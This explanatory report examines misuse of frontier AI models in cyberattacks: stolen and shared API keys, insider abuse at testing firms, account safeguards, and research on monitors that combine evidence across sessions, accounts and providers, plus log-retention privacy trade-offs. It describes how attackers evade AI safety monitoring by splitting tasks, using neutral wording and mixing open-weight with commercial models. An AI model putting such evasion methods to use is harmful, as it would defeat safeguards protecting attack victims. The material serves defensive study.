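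Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected. The group that reportedly gained access had been using Mythos regularly, but for nothing related to cybersecurity, partly to avoid detection. If that is right, no monitor that looks for attacks would have flagged this use. A baseline of the contractor's normal use might have helped detect it, because the contractor's staff had the narrow job of evaluating models, and general use by several people on one login would not have matched that job.

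David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that such a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people in them could use it. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each person has one chance in 1,000 of sharing access during a year, the probability that at least one does so is

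1 − 0.999ⁿ

for n people. That is 63% for 1,000 people and 7% for a red team with 75 users, the limit in Anthropic's program. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and a cap lowers the risk for one organization more than for the program as a whole. With 100 such teams there would be 7,500 users, and a leak somewhere would be almost certain.

Commercial testing software leaks to criminals, who have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating attacks, since the mid-2010s. After two and a half years of preparation, the UK's National Crime Agency led an operation in June 2024 that targeted 690 instances of it at internet providers in 27 countries and got 593 taken down. Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, later announced in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

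An AI provider is much better placed than Fortra to stop misuse, because it controls the computers its model runs on and can cancel a key in seconds. Fortra says that it now takes an average of under a week in the US, and under two weeks worldwide, to get an illegal copy taken down after detecting it. But the provider first has to know that a key is being misused. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month and the thief in the METR case had three weeks, although those periods, unlike Fortra's averages, include the time before anyone noticed.

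### What account security can prevent

Providers wrote their security rules for approved accounts mostly to stop thieves, and the rules do much less about insiders. The table shows what each measure can reasonably achieve.

| Measure | Against a thief | Against an approved insider |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that expire within seven days | Shortens the use of a stolen key | Nothing, since the insider gets the new key |
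| Phishing-resistant login | Stops the use of stolen passwords | Nothing |
| Named users and a limit on their number | Fewer accounts to steal, and less sharing | Shows whose account did it, which may deter |
| Company devices and agreed network addresses | Forces the thief to work through the customer's own systems | Lets the employer inspect the machine |
| Spending caps and alerts | Limits resale | Very little |
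| A target list kept by someone other than the tester | Flags targets the firm is not working on | Flags the same targets |

A seven-day limit on the life of a key would have helped in the longer cases. A key stolen at a random point in its life would work for another three and a half days on average, whereas METR's thief and the ShinyHunters affiliates had three weeks. But many attacks take less than three and a half days. According to Anthropic, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites a finding by the research group Unit 42 that stolen AI keys can reach resellers within minutes.

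Expiry also does little if the thief still has access to the customer's computer. The malware that criminals disguised as AI tools kept watching for new sessions after the victim reset the old ones, and sent those to the criminals too. So a provider that cancels a key should also warn the customer that a device may be infected, or the new key will be stolen too.

Removing long-lived keys is better than replacing them often. The hacktivist's scanner worked because developers had left keys inside published software, and a program that gets a fresh credential each time it runs has no long-lived key to leave there. Anthropic already requires this for Red Team and Specialized Access, which its developer console does not activate in a workspace until the customer has turned off API keys.

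Phishing-resistant login, such as with hardware keys, makes phishing and the use of stolen passwords far less likely to work. In May 2026, attackers who probably wanted free access to frontier models tried to phish METR's staff and tested stolen passwords against its login services. Hardware keys don't prevent the use of a stolen API key, which requires no login, and they don't fully protect a session that the user has already opened. GTG-50020 also ran fake identity-verification pages that passed each victim through to the real check, then kept the verified session. A provider that vets customers with ID documents should expect someone to try this on its customers.

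Restricting access to named users is the natural remedy for the Mythos case, which a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) blamed partly on "shared credentials". Anthropic now lets Red Team customers add only people on the team named in their application. Its smaller Team plans qualify only for Defense Access, and approval there covers every user in the organization. The looser rule seems sensible because the work permitted under Defense Access is the least dangerous. A named user can still hand a laptop to a friend, but the login can then be traced to someone who could lose their job over it.

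The rules on devices and addresses also make theft easier to detect. A red team's activity varies so much that an anomaly score is almost useless, but an agreed list of addresses, like the one OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, rarely changes, so a request from any other address is a strong sign of theft. The exception is a thief with a foothold on the customer's own server, as METR's attacker had on the researcher's.

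Spending caps would have limited METR's loss, and METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that some AI providers log the affected user out and remove the payment card from the account when they detect abuse. These measures work better against resale, which uses credit quickly. One person breaking into one company uses far less, so a careful intruder could stay under a cap that stops a reseller within hours.

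Only the last row of the table comes close to addressing the insider problem. GTG-50020 kept a file defining the scope for each target, much as a tester would, so a scope file written by the person running the agent doesn't prove that the work is authorized. Such a file would be better evidence if a manager entered the client's addresses from the signed contract and the tester could not change them. The provider or the firm could then flag any command aimed at another address. Martin and Goldberg worked for different firms, and an honest manager at either one would have had no reason to add a drone manufacturer that had not hired the firm.

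This adds some time to every job. Scopes change in the middle of a test when the client finds a forgotten server, and the manager would have to approve each change promptly or the testers would be stuck. Small firms may have no second person to approve changes. It also assumes that the insider acts alone. At a firm like Bastion Secure, the manager would be part of the fraud, and the provider would have to contact the client to find out.

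## How attackers adapt to monitoring, and what that leaves in the logs

Thieves and insiders rely on the reputation of an honest account. Other attackers split up their work so that no single record a provider reviews contains enough to raise concern. This usually takes some effort, because somebody has to track the pieces and reassemble them, and that coordination can leave traces.

| What the attacker does | Monitoring it weakens | What may remain |
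|---|---|---|
| Splits a job over many sessions | Classifiers that judge one request or one conversation | The same targets, files and tools across one account's history |
| Splits a job over many accounts | Account-level monitoring | Shared payment details, devices, network addresses or targets |
| Splits a job over several providers | Each provider's monitoring, since each has only a part | Matching servers or targets, if the providers compare them |
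| Describes the work in neutral words | Classifiers that rely on the prompt | The commands, their results and the systems they reach |
| Runs an open-weight model on their own machine | All of it | Nothing at a provider, apart from any earlier work there |

### Traces in real campaigns

Cisco Talos found attackers splitting risky work across sessions and files, and judged this an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. One group built a platform, which Talos calls Hephaestus, that gave its AI agents neutrally worded tasks that did not reveal their purpose. Neutral wording does not change what a command does, and the agent still has to connect to the victim's system. The wording therefore hides much less from a reviewer who reads the tool calls than from a classifier that reads the prompts.

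An attacker who splits up a job also has to store its state somewhere. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that targeted roughly 50 organizations and ran several lines of work in parallel. Its agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions for use in later sessions. When a Claude session reads such a file, the contents appear in Anthropic's records, so one session can reveal the purpose of the others. The GTG-1002 operators revealed less because their own framework tracked progress. An authorized team keeps similar notes on a client, so the notes are evidence of coordination but not of an attack.

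Recurring targets may be the hardest trace for attackers to remove. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. It also staged the malware on disposable servers. A list of known files or addresses would soon have been out of date, but the group kept returning to the Ukrainian government and to drone manufacturers.

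### Adding up weak evidence

Splitting an attack across accounts works because it leaves little evidence in each one. Suppose each piece of an attack is twice as common among attackers as among honest users. One piece raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker from 1:999 to 2:999, which no provider would act on. Ten independent pieces in one account multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making it slightly more likely than not that the account belongs to an attacker. If the attacker spreads the pieces over ten accounts, the odds for each stay at 2:999, so a monitor has to find the pieces and combine them. Combining them gives less evidence in practice than in this example, because the pieces of one project are seldom independent, and steps that honest testers take just as often add no evidence.

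A monitor can keep track of earlier evidence within a session with very little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the internal activity of Reflection AI's model Beam and updates a running state with every token. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the classifier on one extra processor slowed the service by 0.6%.

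A monitor that tracks accounts across sessions cannot reread an account's whole history at every request, so it needs a compact record. The simplest record is the most recent messages, but an attacker can push the incriminating ones out with harmless requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, instead kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history of up to 400, and had a language model judge the user from those. With their larger model, the chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one rose from 71% to 86%. Harmless filler still increased false positives.

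*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses a checklist of the components each attack needs, written in advance by experts. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's answers and marks which components the user has obtained. Marks are permanent, so harmless sessions and repeats change nothing, and the monitor flags the user once the marks cover enough of any one attack. It ignores stated purposes because users can easily reword them. The checklist catches only attacks that an expert has thought of, and it follows a single user ID, so an attacker can evade it with a second account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking users by payment method, device or network address, which are harder to vary between accounts.

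### Linking accounts by their content

A provider can also look for accounts whose requests seem to belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack and a defence to study this in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. In the attack, a weaker open-weight model directed several agents running GPT-5.2 on hacking exercises, giving each agent only a narrow task that resembled ordinary engineering. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

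Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and adds it to the nearest group of earlier requests from any account.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries and drops duplicates.
4. If a request looks suspicious, or enough moderately suspicious entries have built up in its group, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse.

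Six people attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that superficial changes could scatter one attack over neighbouring groups, so the team made the monitor check several related groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to detect, because the attackers reused similar versions across accounts. Few requests reach the monitor's last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

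*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested an easier case, where the whole job stays in one conversation. It used 582 harmful tasks, each typically split into about seven innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless tasks. The table compares monitors that judged each piece or session separately with monitors that combined them.

| Test | Job split over | Caught when judged separately | Caught when combined | Harmless cases flagged |
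|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Messages in one conversation | 78.4% | 95.6% | Up to 10% for both |
| Isak and Dressman | One user's sessions | 44.6% | 75.0% | About 1.8% separately, 3.6% combined |
| Brown and colleagues (2026), 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | Accounts | 75.0% | 81.1–87.2% | 2.7% separately, 2.4–3.1% combined |
| Brown and colleagues (2026), 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | Accounts | 55% | 65.8% | 1.5% for both |

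The false-positive rates for Isak and Dressman follow from their published precision, assuming that half their cases were attacks.

Combining the evidence helped in every test, but the overall catch rate fell as harmless traffic grew. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linked monitor had to flag 4.3% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of attacks, and the ordinary monitor had to flag 9.0%. In a set of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the linked monitor would still refuse about 1,170 harmless ones. Attackers may be much rarer than that in real traffic. If 100 accounts in 100,000 belonged to attackers, the checklist monitor would raise 75 true alarms and nearly 3,600 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

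Many of the alarms also came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each conversation from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. The full-history monitor that caught 95.6% of attacks placed its first flag inside that stretch at most 16.6% of the time, and the best design did so 49.5% of the time. Most of the other designs flagged too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag may be useful on an unknown user's account, but attackers and testers look most alike during preparation.

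### The missing honest testers

None of these tests measured whether a monitor could recognize authorized work. Brown and colleagues' 2026 experiment counted exploit exercises as disallowed and ordinary software engineering as harmless. If five employees of a testing firm worked on one client through separate accounts, they would produce the cluster of related, suspicious requests that the experiment's monitor looks for. A red team that builds a fake login page and a matching email to test a client's staff would likewise meet every item on Isak and Dressman's phishing checklist.

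Alfano and colleagues treat penetration testing as harmful only when its purpose is malicious. But an AI judge decided the purpose from the conversation alone, and left a passage unlabelled whenever its reasoning could support either label. The 93.1% therefore covers only the passages the judge could label, and probably leaves out the hardest dual-use ones.

These monitors can show a provider roughly what it would have seen if the attacker had done everything in one place, but a reviewer still has to find out whether the target's owner agreed to the activity. Links between accounts could also help the provider recognize approved customers. If a firm registered its testers and their current client, the provider could treat five related accounts as one known team, and an unregistered sixth account working on the same client would stand out.

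### Exchanging indicators between providers

When a job spans several providers, each may have a harmless-looking part, and linking accounts inside one company does not help. Providers can exchange indicators, which are identifiers from a known attack that others can search for. Anthropic publishes some with its case studies, including attackers' network addresses, Telegram group identifiers and the places where they stored stolen data. It also shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners.

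A provider that receives such a list can search its own logs for the addresses, read the matching accounts, and pass on anything new. A match should start a review, not a ban, because addresses change hands. A testing firm might rent a cloud server that a criminal gave up a month earlier. If several providers banned accounts automatically, one mistaken entry could shut the firm out of all of them.

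Tools are worse indicators than addresses because the software now spreading among attackers includes frameworks designed for red teams, so a search for one would also find legitimate testers. Shared servers and targets are stronger evidence, especially together. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on how GTG-20006 stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Overlap with an outside report like this lets a provider compare what an account asked for with what happened to the victims, which the provider's own logs often can't show.

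### Whether blocked attackers simply switch models

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids this monitoring. Talos saw one actor give up on a model that refused and finish the task with an uncensored one. Any records are then on the attacker's machine or in the victim's systems. If the attacker instead rents the model from a hosting company, that company may keep logs.

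Critics argue that strict blocks therefore mainly affect defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave this argument some support on November 24, 2026, when it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that red-team frameworks are widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Refusing these attackers the strongest model would probably change little. Lawfare makes a similar argument, citing an independent evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5. The model was competitive on structured security tasks with two American models released one to two months earlier,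 but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The other side replies that frontier models are still ahead where it matters most. AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow security tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found Chinese models consistently behind American ones.

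A lead of a few months makes a substantial difference in capability. AISI measures how long a task, in human expert time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February it estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a frontier model can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as a model four to seven months behind it can. Newer models have since beaten the trend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network by December 1, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability".

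Some attackers evidently think the advantage of commercial models over open-weight ones is worth paying for. The NCSC's mention of resellers suggests that part of the recent rise still runs on commercial models, in sessions that a provider logs under the name of a customer whose account was stolen. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the open-weight model solved none of the hard exercises alone, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents. An attacker who mixes models like this gets much of the benefit of the stronger one, but that model's provider logs half the work.

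Blocking achieves little on work that open models already do well. But blocking help with finding new flaws, or with long attacks that run by themselves, denies attackers that help for perhaps half a year, which matters if defenders use the time to patch. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time.

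Honest testers can also switch models. If a frontier model refuses a firm's request, the firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did for its investigation. If the firm's agent then goes beyond the scope the client authorized, no provider will have a log of it.

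## What monitoring costs in privacy

When a testing firm uses a commercial model, the provider's logs may contain a nearly complete guide to breaking into the client. The tool calls list the machines on the client's network, the software they run, the passwords that worked, and each flaw in the order the tester used it. Clients often need weeks or months to repair what a test finds, and until then a stolen log would be about as useful to a criminal as the tester's own report. A firm can keep its clients' secrets in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it gives up some capability.

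A provider that keeps logs collects many of these guides in one place. If a firm finishes three tests a week, a 30-day log contains findings on about 13 clients at any time (3 × 30 ÷ 7). A provider with 200 such customers would hold findings on about 2,600 organizations. Attackers already target AI companies, although the group that attacked about 30 of them in four days wanted an unreleased model, not logs.

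Testers also owe their clients confidentiality, and a testing contract normally limits who may see the findings. An AI provider that stores the work also holds the client's secrets, and the client may not know it. Other businesses have the same problem with their own customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that adds a new data vendor has to notify all its customers and update its contracts.

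### Who keeps the logs and who may read them

Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rule applies to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. By default, nobody at the company can read the stored conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. When an automated system flags something, one of a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. It may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

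The Cyber Verification Program has stricter rules. Anthropic requires data retention from all participants, even on Opus and Sonnet models that are not on the Covered Models list, and requires human review of flagged activity by default. However, a customer that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos may use the program with zero data retention for internal work only. A bank with that exemption could therefore have its own red team test its systems without Anthropic storing the results, but an outside firm with a duty of confidentiality to the same bank apparently could not.

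Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, does not yet support the human review that the program requires. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the program only if they have a retention exemption, which means Anthropic has agreed not to store their work. The rule is different for ordinary use of Fable 5.1 on Bedrock. Amazon itself keeps the prompts and outputs for human safety review and does not have to share them with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement.

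OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Customers can have their content left out of these logs if OpenAI approves. Approval for Daybreak, OpenAI's security program, does not include zero data retention. A customer that has zero data retention and wants to use GPT-6 Cyber must set up Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for misuse across related requests. The table compares the main arrangements.

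| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for Covered Models | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for 30 days | Approved reviewers, mainly when software flags something |
| Anthropic, older zero data retention | Nobody, apart from flagged sessions | Anthropic, for flagged sessions |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff |
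| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Software only, unless the law requires a person |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | People at OpenAI |

OpenAI can move a customer with zero data retention to either of the last two arrangements for particular models, after telling the customer in writing. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks. A firm that has promised a client zero retention therefore needs to watch for these notices, since OpenAI can change the terms mid-contract.

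Zero data retention also does not cover all of a tester's data. Files that a tester uploads through Anthropic's file service stay until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the customer. Anthropic may keep data from its hosted code-execution tool for up to 30 days. A tester who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account is not covered by the firm's agreement. Claude Code transcripts that business customers can retrieve through Anthropic's Compliance API are kept for six years by default, unless zero data retention is in effect or the customer sets a shorter period. Over six years, a firm that runs three tests a week would accumulate transcripts from more than 900 tests.

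### What each design lets a provider detect

Anthropic wants to keep data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In one of its examples, a jailbreak attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Each attempt can look like a typo or an ordinary retry, but the series is easy to recognize. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar example from OpenAI, in which several conversations each look like normal research but together suggest a cyberattack.

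| Design | What the provider can detect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full retention with human review | Patterns over 30 days, including links between accounts | Anything older than the window |
| Retention of flagged sessions only | What a classifier caught, with the surrounding session | Earlier steps that looked harmless |
| Automated review without storage | Harm visible in one request or conversation | Slow or divided attacks |
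| Customer-held logs with automated review | Patterns in the customer's own traffic | A dishonest customer |
| Aggregate analysis | New kinds of use across all customers | Which account was responsible |

In the tests described earlier, monitors that combined evidence across sessions or accounts detected up to 30 percentage points more attacks than monitors that judged each piece separately. A provider that discards all usage data immediately loses most of that gain, though its classifiers can still catch whatever is detectable during the conversation.

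Human review lets a provider clear its software's false alarms, but it also means that a person reads honest customers' work. If a reviewer opened every account flagged in the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, they would see the client data of 999 honest testers in order to find 90 attackers. Running a second automated check first would cut the 999 to about ten, so providers could greatly reduce the intrusion and still keep human review.

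Anthropic described a system called Clio in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation that leaves out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few users. Analysts see a description of each group, such as "help writing network scanners", and its approximate size.

A provider could use this kind of analysis to learn that requests to disguise malware had doubled in a month, and so decide where to improve its classifiers. The analysis would not identify a lone attacker on a testing firm's account, because dropping small groups to protect privacy also removes rare behaviour. Anthropic could trace a suspicious group back to its accounts, but that would turn the aggregate study into ordinary account monitoring, with the same need for rules on who may see the data.

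### A theft noticed three weeks late

Suppose a thief copies a testing firm's API key on March 1 and uses it from another computer until the firm notices on March 22. The thief breaks into a dental chain on March 3 and a law firm on March 10, then asks the model on March 17 how much the law firm's files might sell for. The testing firm's own staff use the same key throughout. When the testing firm discovers the theft, somebody has to find out which companies to warn.

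With full retention, the provider has records of all three weeks, but the oldest will start to expire on March 31, so it has nine days to open an investigation and stop the deletion. If the firm had taken five weeks to notice, the record of the first break-in would already be gone. The hacktivist who spent a month on stolen keys nearly reached the end of such a window, and the January incident in Anthropic's own tests, which took about seven months to surface, would have been far outside it. Reviewers would also have to read some of the firm's genuine tests, and get the firm's help, to separate them from the thief's work.

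A provider that keeps only flagged sessions might know about the law firm but not the dental chain. Approval for offensive work relaxes the classifiers, so both break-ins could pass as permitted testing. The question about selling files would more likely be flagged, because Anthropic prohibits extortion in every tier. Flag-based retention therefore keeps less evidence on an approved account than on an ordinary one, even though a thief can do more with the approved account.

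If the provider reviewed usage automatically without storing customer content, it might block the question about selling files but would later know little except that it had blocked it. It would still have account data, which OpenAI treats separately from customer content. Usage statistics could show that traffic rose on March 1. If the provider also kept the network addresses, it could probably establish that the theft happened and when, but not who the victims were. The firm's own records wouldn't help, because the thief worked on a different computer.

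Customer-held logs would work best in this case if they record every request made with the key, because the thief's sessions would then be in the firm's own storage. The firm knows its clients, so it could quickly exclude the genuine tests, leaving the dental chain and the law firm. It might also have needed less than three weeks, because Anthropic's planned version would analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials, among other things, and send alerts to the customer.

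But if the thief stole the key by breaking into the firm's cloud account, the logs might be in the same account, and the thief could read every client's findings or delete the evidence. A provider could detect altered or missing records without holding their contents by keeping a cryptographic hash of each one, a short string computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone edits it. In any case, a testing firm should keep these logs in an account that its testers and their software cannot reach.

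### When the customer holds the evidence

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's option for storing logs with the customer. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and promised a phased release from autumn 2026. The customer holds the data under its own encryption keys, automated systems check it, and no Anthropic employee has to read it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to assign people to handle the alerts. A large bank already has staff for this, but at a firm of three testers, the person who receives an alert about a suspicious session may be the person who ran it.

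In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can choose to share more. A penetration tester, for example, could send the client's permission letter without the transcript. This would keep the client's vulnerabilities private and provide evidence of authorization that the transcript can't.

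The category is least useful for approved testers, however. An alert for exploit development would be alarming on a furniture shop's account, but on a red team's account it would be ordinary work. Without the content, OpenAI could not see that the target was a hospital that had not hired anyone to test it. It would depend on the customer to report this, and a firm like Bastion Secure, the FIN7 front company, would have every reason not to. An honest employer could use its own logs to catch a dishonest employee, so customer-held records would work much better against that kind of insider than against a fraudulent firm.

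CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who says Anthropic and OpenAI differ over who holds the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He adds that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without removing it, and that the hard part is verifying such a system. Anthropic's newer option has since brought the two companies closer together.

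Both companies say their systems can find misuse spread across accounts, but in their announcements they don't explain how this would work when the accounts belong to different customers, each with its own storage and keys. If an attacker used the hacktivist's method of spreading one attack over many stolen keys, no single customer's records would contain much of it. If the systems compare records only within one customer, leaving logs with customers would lose some of the ability to detect such attacks that full retention provides.

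### Clients, the law and discouraged research

A testing firm can address the confidentiality objection by asking clients for permission to use an AI system. Its contract could name the AI provider, state how long the provider keeps data and who may read it, and let the client refuse. Some clients would refuse, and for them the firm could use a model on its own machines. Asking is more honest than not telling clients, and it also produces a useful document that mentions both the client and the AI system.

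The firm could also replace client names and addresses with placeholders before sending anything to the provider. This protects the client if someone steals the log, but it weakens account review, because the identity of the targets is among the best evidence of whether a test is authorized. To a reviewer, a careful tester who hides a client's name would look much like an attacker who hides a victim's. If providers want testers to leave names in, they have to offer a log that testers can trust.

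Monitoring can also raise problems under data-protection law, because a test log can contain employees' names, password hashes (scrambled passwords that attackers try to recover) and sometimes customers' records. Those people have no relationship with the AI company and probably don't know that it has their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

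The GDPR protects personal data, whether or not it is proprietary, and allows storage if there is a legal basis, a time limit, and a contract with any company that processes the data on another's behalf. Its preamble recognizes network security as a legitimate interest. On these terms, a company can fairly easily defend keeping logs for thirty days and then deleting them automatically, but would find it harder to defend keeping a session for two years because software flagged it by mistake. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard advises testers to prove access without opening the records, which also helps because data they never open seldom reaches the log.

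Monitoring may also discourage legitimate research. Someone who has found an unpublished flaw in widely used software has good reason not to describe it to a company that might store the description and show it to a reviewer. There is little evidence on how often researchers hold back. The nearest comparison is with regulated companies. Many of them found the models difficult to use under the retention rule and objected strongly enough that Anthropic offered an alternative. Independent researchers have less influence than a bank and cannot negotiate an exemption as easily.

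A provider can answer that recording the flaw in a log with controlled access is safer than leaving everyone unable to trace stolen keys. This argument is reasonable for the strongest models but weaker for work that an open-weight model does nearly as well, because a researcher who distrusts the provider can switch to that model, and the provider then loses both the customer and the log.

### Whether exemptions weaken detection where it matters most

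Anthropic requires retention for its most capable models because misusing them could do the most harm, so an exemption removes records where the company considers them most necessary.

Until the customer-held option is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. On Amazon's services, this exemption lasts until December 31, 2026. Retention for 30 days remains the default, including for Fable 5.2, which came out in November, although CX Today's headline suggests that Anthropic dropped the requirement. Anthropic can withdraw an exemption in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers still apply to exempt customers.

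The argument for exempting these customers from retention is that few of them are likely to be attackers. An established bank that uses Fable on its own documents presents little danger, and a 30-day copy of those documents would be a serious liability if it leaked. But a thief who steals a customer's key also gets its exemption, and Anthropic cites the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason for retention.

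The most worrying customers are therefore those that are exempt and also approved for offensive work, because classifiers block less of what they do and nobody stores it. The limit to internal use keeps this group small, but it doesn't stop someone who steals an account from using it to attack outsiders. For these customers, Anthropic could reasonably require customer-held logs as soon as they are available and reject any request from outside an agreed list of network addresses. OpenAI already requires such a list for GPT-6 Cyber, and checking it doesn't require reading anyone's prompts.
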